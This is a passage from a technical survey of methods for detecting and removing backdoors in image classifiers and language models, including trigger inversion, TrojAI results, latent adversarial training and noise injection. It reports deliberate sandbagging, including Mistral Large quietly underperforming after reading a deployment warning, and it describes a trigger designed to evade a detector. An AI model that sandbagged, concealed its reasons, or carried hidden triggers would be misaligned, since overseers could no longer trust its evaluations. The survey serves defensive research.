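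Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Post-Training Reverse-Engineering Defense Against Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, object that UNICORN may have to train two extra networks for every suspected target, or for every pair of classes. Their own method, CEPA, makes no assumption about how the trigger alters an image. It gives each clean image x its own change δₓ and requires only that all the changes have a similar effect inside the network. For a source class and a target class t, it minimises the average of

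−log pₜ(x + δₓ) + λ‖f(x + δₓ) − f(x) − μ‖²

where pₜ is the probability the network gives to class t, f(x) now stands for the activations in an internal layer, and μ is the average shift in those activations. The changes start at zero, and the search stops once about 90% of the images are misclassified, which keeps the changes small.

CEPA then divides the spread of the shifts by the length of their average. Suppose two images in a backdoored network shift by (10, 1) and (10, −1). The average shift is (10, 0) and the spread is 1, so the ratio is 0.1. Two unrelated adversarial examples might shift by (1, 3) and (1, −3), which gives a ratio of 3. An unusually low ratio suggests a backdoor, because a backdoored network has learned one strong internal signal that many different changes can produce. Li and colleagues tested CEPA on patches, blended pictures, warps and a faint chessboard pattern,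 using only ten clean images per class, and report a clear signal for all four types of trigger.

A defender can also search without naming a target class. In *TOP*, Huster and Ekwedike (2021) find a change that makes the network misclassify one image as any other class, then add the same change to other images. This usually fails on the other images if the network is clean, but in a backdoored network the easiest change is often close to the trigger, which works on most images. Their term "fool rate" means the share of images whose label flips under a change made for another image.

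They trained small networks on Fashion MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. In one architecture, the fool rate was 8% for the clean network, 30% with a checkerboard trigger and 31% with a watermark. They also tried a trigger with no fixed appearance, which reflected three chosen pixels around their average brightness, so that dark pixels became bright and bright ones dark. This trigger gave a fool rate of 79%, even though no single added pattern reproduces it. To find triggers that are photo filters, they searched for a small image filter instead of a set of pixel changes.

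For the TrojAI tests, Huster and Ekwedike measured these rates at many perturbation strengths and trained a classifier on models already labelled clean or backdoored. The classifier removes the need to choose a threshold by hand, but a buyer with one suspect model won't have labelled models to train it on.

Two methods from 2025 need less data or less access to the network. TRODO starts from out-of-distribution images, which belong to none of the network's classes, and measures how easily small changes make the network classify them as in-distribution. It can therefore work without images from the original task. DeBackdoor needs only the network's outputs, not its gradients. The defender specifies trigger templates, such as a patch of unknown size, position and colour, and the search tries candidates from each template and refines the ones that work best. It can't find a trigger that fits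 none of the templates.

Some triggers are split between two kinds of input. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors in models that answer questions about pictures. These backdoors activate only when one trigger is in the picture and another is in the question, so a search over either input alone would miss them. TIJO optimises both triggers together, using the features of objects in the picture because they are easier to optimise than pixels. It raised the AUC (area under the curve) from 0.6 to 0.92. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

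Each of these methods allows more kinds of change than Neural Cleanse does, so each has more chances to find a natural backdoor, a weakness that nobody planted.

### Searching over words

Gradient descent can't change words in small steps the way it changes a pixel's brightness, and there are far too many strings of tokens to try them all.

One solution is to search over mixtures of tokens. PICCOLO, which Reese and colleagues describe, inserts an unknown word into clean sentences and represents it as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. Gradient descent raises the probabilities of words that help produce the suspected answer. The result is usually a blend of words, and the most likely ones may not work as a trigger when typed in. PICCOLO therefore checks whether the model reacts unusually strongly to any of them. Over 3,839 models, it had an AUC of around 0.9.

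DBS, from the same group, is designed to make the mixture converge on real tokens. It turns each token's score into a weight using a softmax with an adjustable temperature. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 73% and 27%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first token more than 99.99%. A search that starts at a low temperature tends to get stuck on the wrong token, so DBS starts at a high temperature and lowers it gradually.

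In *CSO-LLM*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that many ordinary words also push a classifier towards a particular answer. They trained a small language model to judge film reviews and planted a backdoor that makes it answer "positive" when a negative review ends with "Tell me seriously." They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed negative reviews towards "positive". The top token was "Effective", and "seriously" came 830th. A search that kept only the best few candidates would have lost the trigger at the first step.

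A defender could ban positive words from the search, but no complete list of them exists, and the model's predictions don't help in making one. The backdoored model classified the word "seriously" alone as positive with at least 98% confidence.

Li and colleagues instead look at how a candidate changes the model's activations. They measure the cosine similarity between the shift that the candidate causes and the direction from negative reviews to real positive reviews. This is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A word such as "Effective" moves the activations towards those of real positive reviews, but a planted trigger can produce the answer "positive" without doing so. The search minimises

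J = M + λC

where M is the average probability of the correct answer minus that of the target, and C is the average cosine similarity. With λ = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Effective" falls from 1st place to 2,354th, and "seriously" rises from 830th to 2nd.

Two searches use this score. The greedy search scores every token and keeps the best 20. It then tries adding every token to each of those, keeps the best 20 results, and repeats until a round improves the score by less than 5%. With a vocabulary of 58,000 English tokens, the second step involves more than a million candidates, which is slow but possible. The continuous search uses gradient descent to find a list of numbers of the kind that represents a token inside the model, but the list doesn't have to match a real token. This search can detect a backdoor but can't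 identify the trigger's tokens. On a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the continuous search took 20 minutes and the greedy search took 1,400 minutes (more than 23 hours).

The largest model tested, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters. It was trained to sort questions into seven topics, in 40 backdoored versions and 10 clean ones. A detection counted only if the method also identified the right target.

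| Method | Backdoored models detected, out of 40 | Clean models flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CSO-LLM, greedy search | 38 | 1 |
| CSO-LLM, continuous search | 35 | 2 |
| DBS | 15 | 9 |
| PICCOLO | 1 | 0 |

The greedy search also recovered 55 of the 60 tokens in the planted copies of "Tell me seriously", compared with 13 without the cosine term. PICCOLO's result is surprising given its AUC of around 0.9 in the TrojAI tests. PICCOLO did better on a smaller model that sorted film reviews into two classes, detecting 54 of 80 backdoors with no false alarms, but the greedy search detected 77. Li and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so their configuration choices may explain some of the gap.

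The result depends on which layer is inspected and on the value of λ, and a defender with no known clean model has nothing to tune these settings on. Li and colleagues therefore copy the suspect model, plant their own backdoor in some of the copies, and choose the settings that work best for finding it.

An attacker who knows about the cosine term can use a trigger that sounds positive. With the trigger "fabulous magnificent", neither search found any of the ten backdoored models. But this trigger made the backdoor easier to discover in other ways. Other positive words also activated it, with a median attack success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in models with the "Tell me seriously" trigger, and a filter that removes out-of-place words from prompts caught both trigger words.

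### Searching for the response

All these text methods need a suspected answer as the target of the search. CSO-LLM also assumes that the model chooses from a fixed set of one-token answers, but a defender testing a chatbot has no such set.

BAIT, which Reese and colleagues describe, searches for the planted response instead of the trigger. Suppose an attacker trains a model to reply with a fixed sentence telling the user to click a link. The model learns the sentence as a unit, so if the defender puts the sentence's first word after an ordinary prompt, the model tends to continue with the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for continuations that stay unusually likely whatever the prompt. It has to try tens of thousands of starting points, compared with trillions of possible triggers.

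On more than 120 language models, about half of them backdoored, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98. Five methods that searched for the trigger and the response together averaged 0.61. BAIT also worked on three closed OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. But BAIT depends on the response being the same each time. A backdoor that makes a model switch to German, like the one Souly and colleagues studied, produces different text for every prompt, so there is no fixed sentence for BAIT to find.

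### How TrojAI tested detectors

Researchers who design a detector usually choose the backdoors they test it on. TrojAI separated the two jobs by having research teams submit detectors as self-contained software, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested on hidden models. The detectors ran with no internet connection and nobody from the submitting team present, so that a person couldn't look at the outputs and guess.

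The programme produced 19,264 models over a series of rounds, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny malware classifiers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. In most rounds, the teams received labelled models to practise on, and NIST kept the rest for testing. Later rounds released fewer practice models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored, because a real defender would rarely have many.

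The triggers also became more varied. Early image rounds used coloured polygons on road signs, and later ones added textured shapes and photo filters. A single model could have up to four triggers. For triggers meant to affect only one class, NIST also put the same shape on images of other classes during training and left their labels correct, so that the network would learn to ignore the shape on those classes.

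NIST initially scored teams with cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities to avoid this penalty, so NIST made AUC the main measure.

### What the tests found

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as models grew. They list results for 17 rounds:

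| Type of model | Rounds | AUC of the best inversion team in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93 and 0.96 |
| Text classification, question answering and summarising | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Malware and network traffic | 2 | 0.71 and 0.99 |
| Game-playing agents | 2 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The table overstates how well inversion works in general because it includes only the rounds in which inversion gave acceptable results, somewhat more than half of the total. The perfect scores for game-playing agents are also doubtful as evidence for inversion, because the method Reese and colleagues describe for those rounds measures how an agent's choices respond to small changes in its observations and doesn't reconstruct a trigger.

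The other main approach was weight analysis, which trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models from their weights alone. In a 2022 object-detection round, a simple linear version had an AUC of 0.96, equal to the best inversion result. In that year's image-classification round, it had an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for inversion. But in the 2023 object-detection round, its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.93 for inversion. A more elaborate method based on weight statistics had an AUC of 0.75.

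The first of the two object-detection rounds used two network designs and one dataset, so the practice models used to train a classifier included some much like the test models. The second round used a wider variety of designs and datasets, so its models were less alike. Weight analysis also works less well on larger models, because a backdoor in a large network can be spread over many small weight changes.

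Weight analysis is much faster once the team has trained its classifier. In most of the seven rounds for which Reese and colleagues give times, it processed all the models in less than an hour. Inversion is slower because it has to run a new search for each model. In the first object-detection round, existing methods such as Neural Cleanse took about 50 hours per model, but NIST allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising pairs of classes and parts of the image. However, inversion gives the defender a trigger to test, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability.

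Many inversion methods in TrojAI also relied on practice models, so the two approaches differ less than they seem to. TopoTrigger, for example, searches for triggers made of few separate pieces, then passes their shape, colour and effect to a classifier trained on labelled models. Its accuracy rose by about 10% each time the number of training models grew tenfold. Reese and colleagues found that detectors often overfitted to a round and were sensitive to details such as the learning rate used to train the models. A method that worked on images needed substantial changes before it worked on text. A defender with one unfamiliar model should therefore expect worse results than those in the table.

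### The verdict on large language models

The perfect score for large language models came from a round with only 12 test models, and its backdoors were unusually easy to find. NIST had trained the models to give a fixed response to a fixed phrase. One trigger was "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a backdoored model given "mercury" would always complete the phrase, so the defender could find the trigger by letting the model generate text.

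NIST then made the backdoors harder to find. In a later round, the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the triggered model answered the user's question properly before adding an advertisement for a made-up product, which varied with the question. Reese and colleagues list no inversion result for that round.

A backdoor can be harder to detect when it works less reliably. In the easy round, every trigger had an attack success rate above 95%. The four best detectors gave widely varying results on 12 models with less reliable triggers, and the worst of them did little better than guessing. The effect was much smaller in an earlier question-answering round. The median fall in AUC there was below 0.05, even though most of the weaker backdoors scored only between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where NIST normally required at least 0.75.

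Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models are a security crisis, and that traditional detection methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. Their reasons are that there are too many possible inputs to search, and that a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation instead of a particular phrase.

That conclusion is too strong for some uses of language models. BAIT can find a fixed response, and CSO-LLM, which came out later in 2026, can find a short fixed trigger when the model chooses from a known list of answers. Neither has been shown to work when both the trigger and the response can vary. The models in these tests had at most 9 billion parameters, apart from the three closed OpenAI models.

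## Perturbing activations and weights

A latent perturbation lets the defender skip the trigger and search for the internal change it causes. Suppose a language model contains a hidden unit h that outputs 1 when the prompt includes a particular string of 20 tokens and 0 otherwise, and the model answers safely when the score 3 − 5h is above zero. The string lowers the score from 3 to −2. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^90 strings of that length, and a string that is almost right still leaves h at 0, so a defender searching over inputs can't tell when they are close. But the slope of the score with respect to h is −5 on every prompt, so a defender who can change activations directly only has to follow that slope, increasing h until it passes 0.6 and the score turns negative.

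The search doesn't use the trigger, so in principle it works equally well whether h responds to gibberish, plain English, the year 2024 or a topic of conversation. But the defender needs some way to recognise the bad behaviour. In a real network, the signal is also spread over many activations and mixed with signals that the network needs for ordinary work.

A network can be split into an early part f, which turns an input x into activations, and a later part g, which turns activations into an output. If x* is x with the trigger added, then f(x*) = f(x) + δ for some shift δ. Every trigger therefore has a matching shift, but many shifts lead to activations that no input produces. Allowing these extra activations makes the search easier, but it also means that a bad output g(f(x) + δ) doesn't prove that any input would cause it.

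### From a proposal to an experiment

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposed training models against such shifts. A search procedure called the Surgeon is given the model's activations and planned output, and looks for a change to the activations that makes the output as bad as possible. Training then adjusts the model to behave well despite the change. Jermyn's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a hard cryptographic problem. Nobody can write that input without solving the problem, but the Surgeon only has to find the change in activations that the solution would cause.

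The Surgeon needs limits, because it could make any model produce any word by changing the last layer's activations enough. Jermyn suggests keeping it away from the last few layers, letting it change perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. If the Surgeon still wins every time, the limits are too loose.

The proposal fails if the model's internals are so tangled that no simple change flips the switch. Jermyn thinks that a model that is already robustly deceptive can't be fixed, so the training would have to start early. In a comment on the post, Jozdien asked whether this training would itself push a model towards tangled internals. Stephen Casper replied that a model could bring this about only if it knew its own activations and could manipulate them. His reply answers the worry that a scheming model would tangle its own internals, but not the simpler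 worry that gradient descent would do it. Gradient descent can lower the training loss either by removing the switch or by moving it out of the Surgeon's reach.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested an untargeted version, in which the search looks for any shift that increases the model's error on correctly labelled data. For training examples (x, y), loss L and a maximum shift length ε, the training solves

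min over weights of Σ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y).

They planted eight backdoors in an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Four were triggered by a 64-by-64-pixel patch, and four by a natural feature that already appeared in some of the photographs. They then trained the network on clean images in three ways: with shifts to the activations, ordinary adversarial changes to the pixels, and random shifts of the activations. Each method loses some accuracy on clean images in exchange for accuracy on triggered ones, so they ran each one at many strengths and measured the area under the curve of its best trade-offs.

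Latent training improved this area by 68% more than pixel-level training did for the patch triggers, but by only 1.5% more for the natural triggers. This suggests that how well latent methods work depends on what the trigger looks like, at least when the defender hasn't specified which behaviour to look for.

The results on text were mixed. In a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, latent training removed backdoors only 1% better than perturbing the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the network's input. Casper and colleagues also planted eight keyword triggers in the language model Llama-2-7b-chat and tried to remove them with each of two clean datasets. Latent training worked better than embedding-level training with one dataset and worse with the other. Under some settings, all three kinds of training made a backdoor stronger, which a defender who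 doesn't know the trigger can't measure.

### Targeted latent adversarial training

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, direct the search towards a specific bad behaviour. The defender needs prompts x, each with a good answer y and a bad answer ỹ. The training repeats four steps:

1. Run the prompt through f to get its activations.
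2. Find a shift δ that makes the bad answer likely, by reducing L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) with gradient descent. Whenever δ grows longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε.
3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the model's weights to reduce L(g(f(x) + δ), y), so that the model gives the good answer despite the shift.
4. Train on ordinary helpful examples as well, so that the model stays useful.

The search changes activations only at the prompt's tokens. Sheshadri and colleagues got better results from perturbing several layers at once, with a separate limit on the length of the perturbation at each layer, and settled on four evenly spaced layers.

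Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five language models from a competition run by Rando and colleagues. Each model normally refuses harmful requests but complies when the prompt contains a secret keyword. Sheshadri's team used a public dataset of paired harmless and harmful answers, which represents the bad behaviour only in general terms. They did not use the keywords or the models' triggered outputs.

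Their baseline was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make the better of two answers more likely and the worse one less likely. The latent version adds shifts at layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 that push the model to prefer the harmful answer. A separate reward model scored the results, with higher scores for safer answers:

| Trigger | With trigger, before training | With trigger, after preference training alone | With trigger, after adding latent shifts | Without trigger, after adding latent shifts |
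|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |

In the fifth model, whose trigger was CalatheaOrnata, preference training alone made the backdoor slightly stronger.

The latent shifts greatly raised the triggered scores and lowered the score on a standard test of general knowledge by less than one percentage point. But the last two columns still differ, so the backdoor isn't completely gone. For ILoveAppleJuice, the trigger still lowers the score by almost 4 points. Adding approximate triggers that a competition team had reconstructed raised the triggered scores further, to 3.38 for SpyL4bb and 0.69 for ILoveAppleJuice, so a search over inputs can help a latent search even when it doesn't find the exact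 trigger.

The experiment tests whether the method removes backdoors, not whether it detects them. A defender who ran the same training on a clean model would get back a slightly different model and still not know whether anyone had planted a backdoor. Every trigger was an arbitrary string. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest their method solves the problem posed by Hubinger and colleagues' models, which react to the year, but they didn't test it on those models. All the models they tested had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended on the choice of data, layers and shift length. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't directly check those choices.

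### One shift for every prompt

Sheshadri and colleagues compute a new shift for each prompt, whereas *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) looks for a single shift that works on all prompts. Zeng, Sun and colleagues had found that in each of several backdoored language models, adding the trigger moved the activations of different prompts in roughly the same direction at the 9th of 32 layers. CEPA relies on a similar regularity in image classifiers.

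BEEAR therefore looks for the universal perturbation δ that minimises the average of

L(g(f(x) + δ), bad answer) − L(g(f(x) + δ), good answer)

over a set of harmful requests. The bad answer can be as short as the word "Sure", and δ applies only to the last few tokens of the prompt, which have the most influence on what the model writes next. BEEAR then trains the model to give the good answer despite δ, along with ordinary examples to preserve its abilities, and repeats both steps until its performance settles. The defender doesn't need the trigger, its position or a reference model.

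Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR on eight backdoored models. It reduced the attack success rate from above 95% to below 1% in models backdoored through poisoned human feedback. The eighth model was their own copy of Hubinger and colleagues' design, with "Current year: 2024" as the trigger, and its attack success rate fell from 47% to 0%.

This is the best result so far for a latent method on a trigger in plain English, though the trigger was a fixed ten-token phrase rather than the idea of a year expressed in any wording. Zeng and colleagues also took the defence's data from the pool they had used to train the backdoored model, setting aside 5% of it, and a buyer wouldn't have that pool.

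Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of either targeted method in 2025 or 2026, on models of any size. More recent work on removal makes different assumptions. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) uses known backdoors to remove unknown ones, and reports that average attack success rates afterwards were 3% to 6% in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its triggers were a word, a sentence and a paragraph. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) edits the weights directly but assumes the defender knows the trigger.

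### Searching without naming a behaviour

Both targeted methods need examples of the bad behaviour. A defender who can't guess what an attacker planted could instead search for any internal change that has an unusually large effect, then read the model's resulting output.

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, do this with unsupervised steering vectors. They add a vector v to the activations at an early layer, say the 6th, and measure how far the activations move at a later one, say the 10th. In its simplest form, the search maximises

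Σ ‖h_t(v) − h_t(0)‖², with ‖v‖ fixed at R,

where h_t(v) is the later layer's activation at token t when v is present. Different random starting points lead to different vectors, and the search can also require each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. The formula doesn't mention any behaviour.

If the vector's length R is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish. In most cases Mack and Turner tried, an intermediate length produced fluent text that differed from the model's usual answer. Random vectors of the same length usually changed only the wording of that answer. Their explanation is that trained networks are stable against random noise, so a short vector with a large effect must point in a direction that the network uses.

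The post describes 32 vectors trained on Qwen-14B-Chat, using a single prompt that the model normally refuses to answer. Most of the vectors only changed the wording of the refusal. Of the four interesting ones the post examines, two moved the answer into a fantasy game and two made the model comply. The effects carried over to other prompts. For example, one of the game vectors made the model give Minecraft instructions when asked about taming a cat.

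The vectors also revealed backdoors that the researchers had planted in Qwen-1.8B, a much smaller model, on a simple arithmetic task. A single prompt was enough, with no trigger and no description of the planted behaviour. Mack and Turner report that the method didn't find subtler backdoors.

A defender may struggle to recognise a subtle behaviour even after triggering it. If a backdoored model writes slightly flawed code, a single steered answer will look much like an ordinary mistake. But the defender can apply the steering vector to hundreds of prompts and check whether the same kind of flaw keeps appearing.

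The two vectors that overcame refusals also show why BEEAR can't detect backdoors on its own. Nobody had planted a backdoor in Qwen-14B-Chat for that experiment, but a fixed shift still made it comply with a harmful request.

### Adding noise to the weights

Random changes to a network are better at breaking a mechanism than at starting one. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) looked for models that sandbag, or deliberately do badly on tests. One way to build such a model is to lock its abilities behind a password. This is a backdoor in reverse, because the model performs well only when the trigger is present, and the defender sees its suppressed performance on every ordinary prompt.

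They added Gaussian noise to the weights, increasing its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and tested the model at each level. They repeated the sweep with five random seeds. The improvement ratio is the best score from any noisy version of the model divided by the score without noise. If a model already performs as well as it can, noise should only lower its score, so the ratio should stay close to 1. In a locked model, noise may damage the lock before it damages the hidden ability, which could raise the ratio above 1.

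DeepSeek Math 7B, locked on school mathematics problems, had a ratio of 5.0 without the password and 1.0 with it. For a locked version of Mistral-7B, tested on questions about hazardous knowledge, the corresponding ratios were 3.1 and 1.0. The method also worked on a model that nobody had trained or told to underperform. Mistral Large, with about 120 billion parameters, found a note in its test environment warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. It answered 20 of 30 problems correctly. Two noisy versions answered all 30 correctly, and their written reasoning never mentioned the note.

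Tice and colleagues argue that the ratio needs no comparison with a clean model, but their own figures make that doubtful. The highest ratio for a model doing its best was 1.14, and the lowest for a sandbagging model was 1.18. Because the ratio uses the best of several hundred noisy versions, luck alone will push it above 1, especially on a short test. Still, a classifier given only the ratios told the two groups apart 96% of the time, including on models outside its training set, so most cases were much clearer than the closest ones.

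The method doesn't transfer directly to ordinary backdoors. An ordinary backdoored model already behaves normally without the trigger, so breaking the backdoor doesn't visibly change the test score. Noise would have to switch the backdoor on, and Mack and Turner's experience with random vectors suggests that it rarely would. Tice and colleagues also warn that harder tasks, such as software engineering, may depend on more fragile abilities, which noise could destroy along with the lock.

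### Perturbing neurons to start the backdoor

Optimising the changes to the weights, instead of choosing them at random, can switch a backdoor on. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) multiply each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias, the constant added to its input, by 1 + ξ. They use gradient ascent to choose values of δ and ξ between −ε and ε that increase the network's error on clean images.

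Suppose a neuron that detects the trigger receives a weighted input of 0.5 on a clean image and has a bias of −0.6. The sum is −0.1, so the ReLU outputs 0. With ε = 0.4, the search can raise the weighted input to 0.7 and the bias to −0.36. The sum is now 0.34, so the neuron fires with no trigger in the image.

Wu and Wang compared three networks trained on CIFAR-10, one clean, one backdoored with a fixed trigger and one backdoored with a trigger that varied from image to image. For the same ε, the backdoored networks made more errors than the clean one, and most of their errors went to the attacker's target class. The clean network's errors also favoured one class, but much less strongly. A defender can therefore get a hint of the target class without reconstructing the trigger, even when the trigger varies between images.

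They used this sensitivity to decide which neurons to remove. Their method scales each neuron's weights by a mask between 0 and 1, and adjusts the masks to keep the network accurate both with and without the worst-case perturbation. It then deletes the neurons whose masks end up below 0.2. An 18-layer network has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 clean images were enough to set the masks. Across six attacks, the average attack success rate fell by 96 percentage points and clean accuracy by 1.5. For the blend attack, which mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 0.46%.

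A more thorough search can make the result worse. These are Wu and Wang's results for the blend attack:

| Steps used to find each perturbation | Attack success rate with ε = 0.1 | Attack success rate with ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 13.4% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 31.3% |

A weak search misses some of the backdoor's neurons, while a strong one makes so many neurons look suspicious that the method can't pick out the backdoor's. The defender can't compute either column of results, because measuring an attack success rate requires the trigger. Wu and Wang recommend tuning the settings on a known attack, and found that settings chosen this way also worked on the blend attack.

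A later test of the pruning method had much worse results. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, applied it to six attacks on the same dataset and network design, with five times as many clean images. Attacks still succeeded 49% of the time on average after pruning. Pruning almost eliminated three attacks, but the other three still worked more than 90% of the time, including the blend attack at 91%. The two groups trained their own backdoored networks, and differences in training or pruning settings may explain the gap, an uncertainty that a defender with an unfamiliar network also faces.

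### Calculating the smallest shift

Iwahana and colleagues have a method of their own, which starts from the trigger-activated change. This is the average difference that the trigger makes to a neuron's activation:

TAC = average over x of [activation on x with the trigger − activation on x].

Neurons whose activations change a lot when the trigger is added matter most to the backdoor, but calculating this change requires the trigger. Iwahana and colleagues estimate the change from clean images, using only the last layer before the network's final classification.

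At that point, everything still to come is linear. Let z_i be the activations for clean image i, and let w_k be the final weights for class k. For each class k, the method finds the shortest shift s_k that moves every clean image into that class:

minimise ‖s_k‖², subject to (w_k − w_j)·(z_i + s_k) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every image i.

This is a convex problem, so a standard solver finds the true minimum. The searches described so far use gradient descent on problems where it can stop at a poor solution.

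With two classes, let u be the difference between their weights, and suppose the image furthest from class k has u·z = −5. The shortest shift then points along u and has length 5/‖u‖. This length is 5 if ‖u‖ is 1, but only 0.5 if training on poisoned data has raised ‖u‖ to 10. As with the masks in Neural Cleanse, the attacker's target class should need an unusually small change.

The method converts the lengths into z-scores, the number of standard deviations by which each class differs from the average, and flags a class whose score is low enough. It identified the right class in all 18 combinations of six attacks and three datasets:

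| Dataset | Classes | Lowest score in the clean network | Lowest scores in the backdoored networks | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −1.48 | −2.35 to −2.92 | −2.0 |
| Road signs | 43 | −1.52 | −2.66 to −4.65 | −2.0 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | −2.45 | −4.18 to −6.85 | −3.5 |

The estimated shift for the target class also closely matched the true trigger-activated change in the networks that Iwahana and colleagues examined.

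The threshold depends on the dataset, and the one for CIFAR-10 would have flagged the clean TinyImageNet network. This is partly because the lowest possible score with C classes is −√(C − 1), which is −3 for 10 classes and about −14 for 200. With two classes, the lower score is −1 whenever the lengths differ, so the test, like Neural Cleanse, can't distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one. The comparison also included only one clean network per dataset, too few to estimate the test's false-alarm rate.

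To remove the backdoor, Iwahana and colleagues train the network to classify images correctly even with the target class's shift added to their activations. BEEAR does the same for language models, with a shift found by gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, Iwahana and colleagues' method reduced the average attack success rate from 99.7% to 2.4% and clean accuracy from 93.7% to 92.2%. SAU, a fine-tuning method that doesn't try to identify backdoor neurons, reduced attack success to 1.1% but left clean accuracy at 90.0%.

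All six attacks sent every triggered image to a single target class. Gu and colleagues also built a backdoor that makes the network classify each digit as the next one up, so the target class depends on the digit. No single shift would reproduce that effect, and the lengths might not stand out.

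## Telling a planted backdoor from an ordinary weakness

A successful search proves only that some perturbation produces the behaviour, and many clean models have such a perturbation too. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran ABS, a trigger-inversion scanner, on 552 clean image classifiers from the TrojAI competition, and it flagged 218 of them as backdoored.

### How clean models cause false alarms

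Clean networks are sensitive to perturbations off the data manifold, so a search can find a nearby decision boundary that nobody planted. This would happen in the two-dimensional classifier with a leftover weight.

A model can also learn a trigger-like shortcut from its training data. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, define a natural backdoor as a fixed change to the input that makes a normally trained model give the wrong answer on most inputs, although a person would still give the right one. They searched 56 models downloaded from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. When a patch covering 0.9% of the picture was added, one ImageNet classifier assigned 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. Adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews changed another model's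 answer from positive to negative on 90% of the test reviews.

Tao and colleagues attribute natural backdoors mainly to the make-up of the dataset, and partly to the model's design and training method. An example from Liu and colleagues shows how ordinary data can cause one. They found a 25-by-25-pixel patch that made a clean ImageNet classifier label 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos, another small bird. The patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak, which do indicate a junco, but the classifier responds to them even in the corner of a hummingbird photograph.

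Jermyn pointed out a further problem with latent searches, which is that a large enough change to the activations will force any model into any output. Suppose a defender replaces all of a layer's activations for a photograph of a cat with those for a photograph of a dog. The later layers then receive the same input as they would for the dog photograph, so every network that recognises the dog will answer "dog". Replacing the activations is equivalent to adding a large shift to them, so a latent hit is little evidence of a backdoor unless the shift is small compared with what a clean model would need.

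Two papers that Tao co-wrote give different weight to whether somebody planted the weakness. Tao and colleagues treat natural and planted backdoors as equally dangerous because an attacker can exploit either. Liu and colleagues argue that users should discard a model with a planted backdoor but can keep one with a natural backdoor and take precautions, since any model that separates two similar kinds of bird may have one. The positions are compatible because the first concerns whether a model is safe to use and the second concerns whether its supplier can be trusted.

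### Size, reach and transfer

The most common test is whether the perturbation is unusually small. Neural Cleanse compares the perturbation found for each class with those found for the others, but some networks have no classes. An encoder, for example, turns an image into a list of numbers for other networks to use. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023) instead compares triggers recovered from clean and backdoored encoders. The triggers from backdoored encoders covered far fewer pixels and clustered towards the bottom right corner, where the planted white square was, while those from clean encoders were scattered across the whole image.

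A small trigger isn't necessarily planted. The patch that Tao and colleagues found in a clean ImageNet model changed about 22 by 22 pixels, roughly a fifth of the area of a planted trigger in another ImageNet model. Planted triggers can also be large, and they ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels in the TrojAI models that Liu and colleagues scanned. The 218 false alarms came from a search limited to 900 pixels. When Liu and colleagues raised the limit to 3,200 to cover the largest planted triggers, ABS flagged more than 400 of the 552 clean models.

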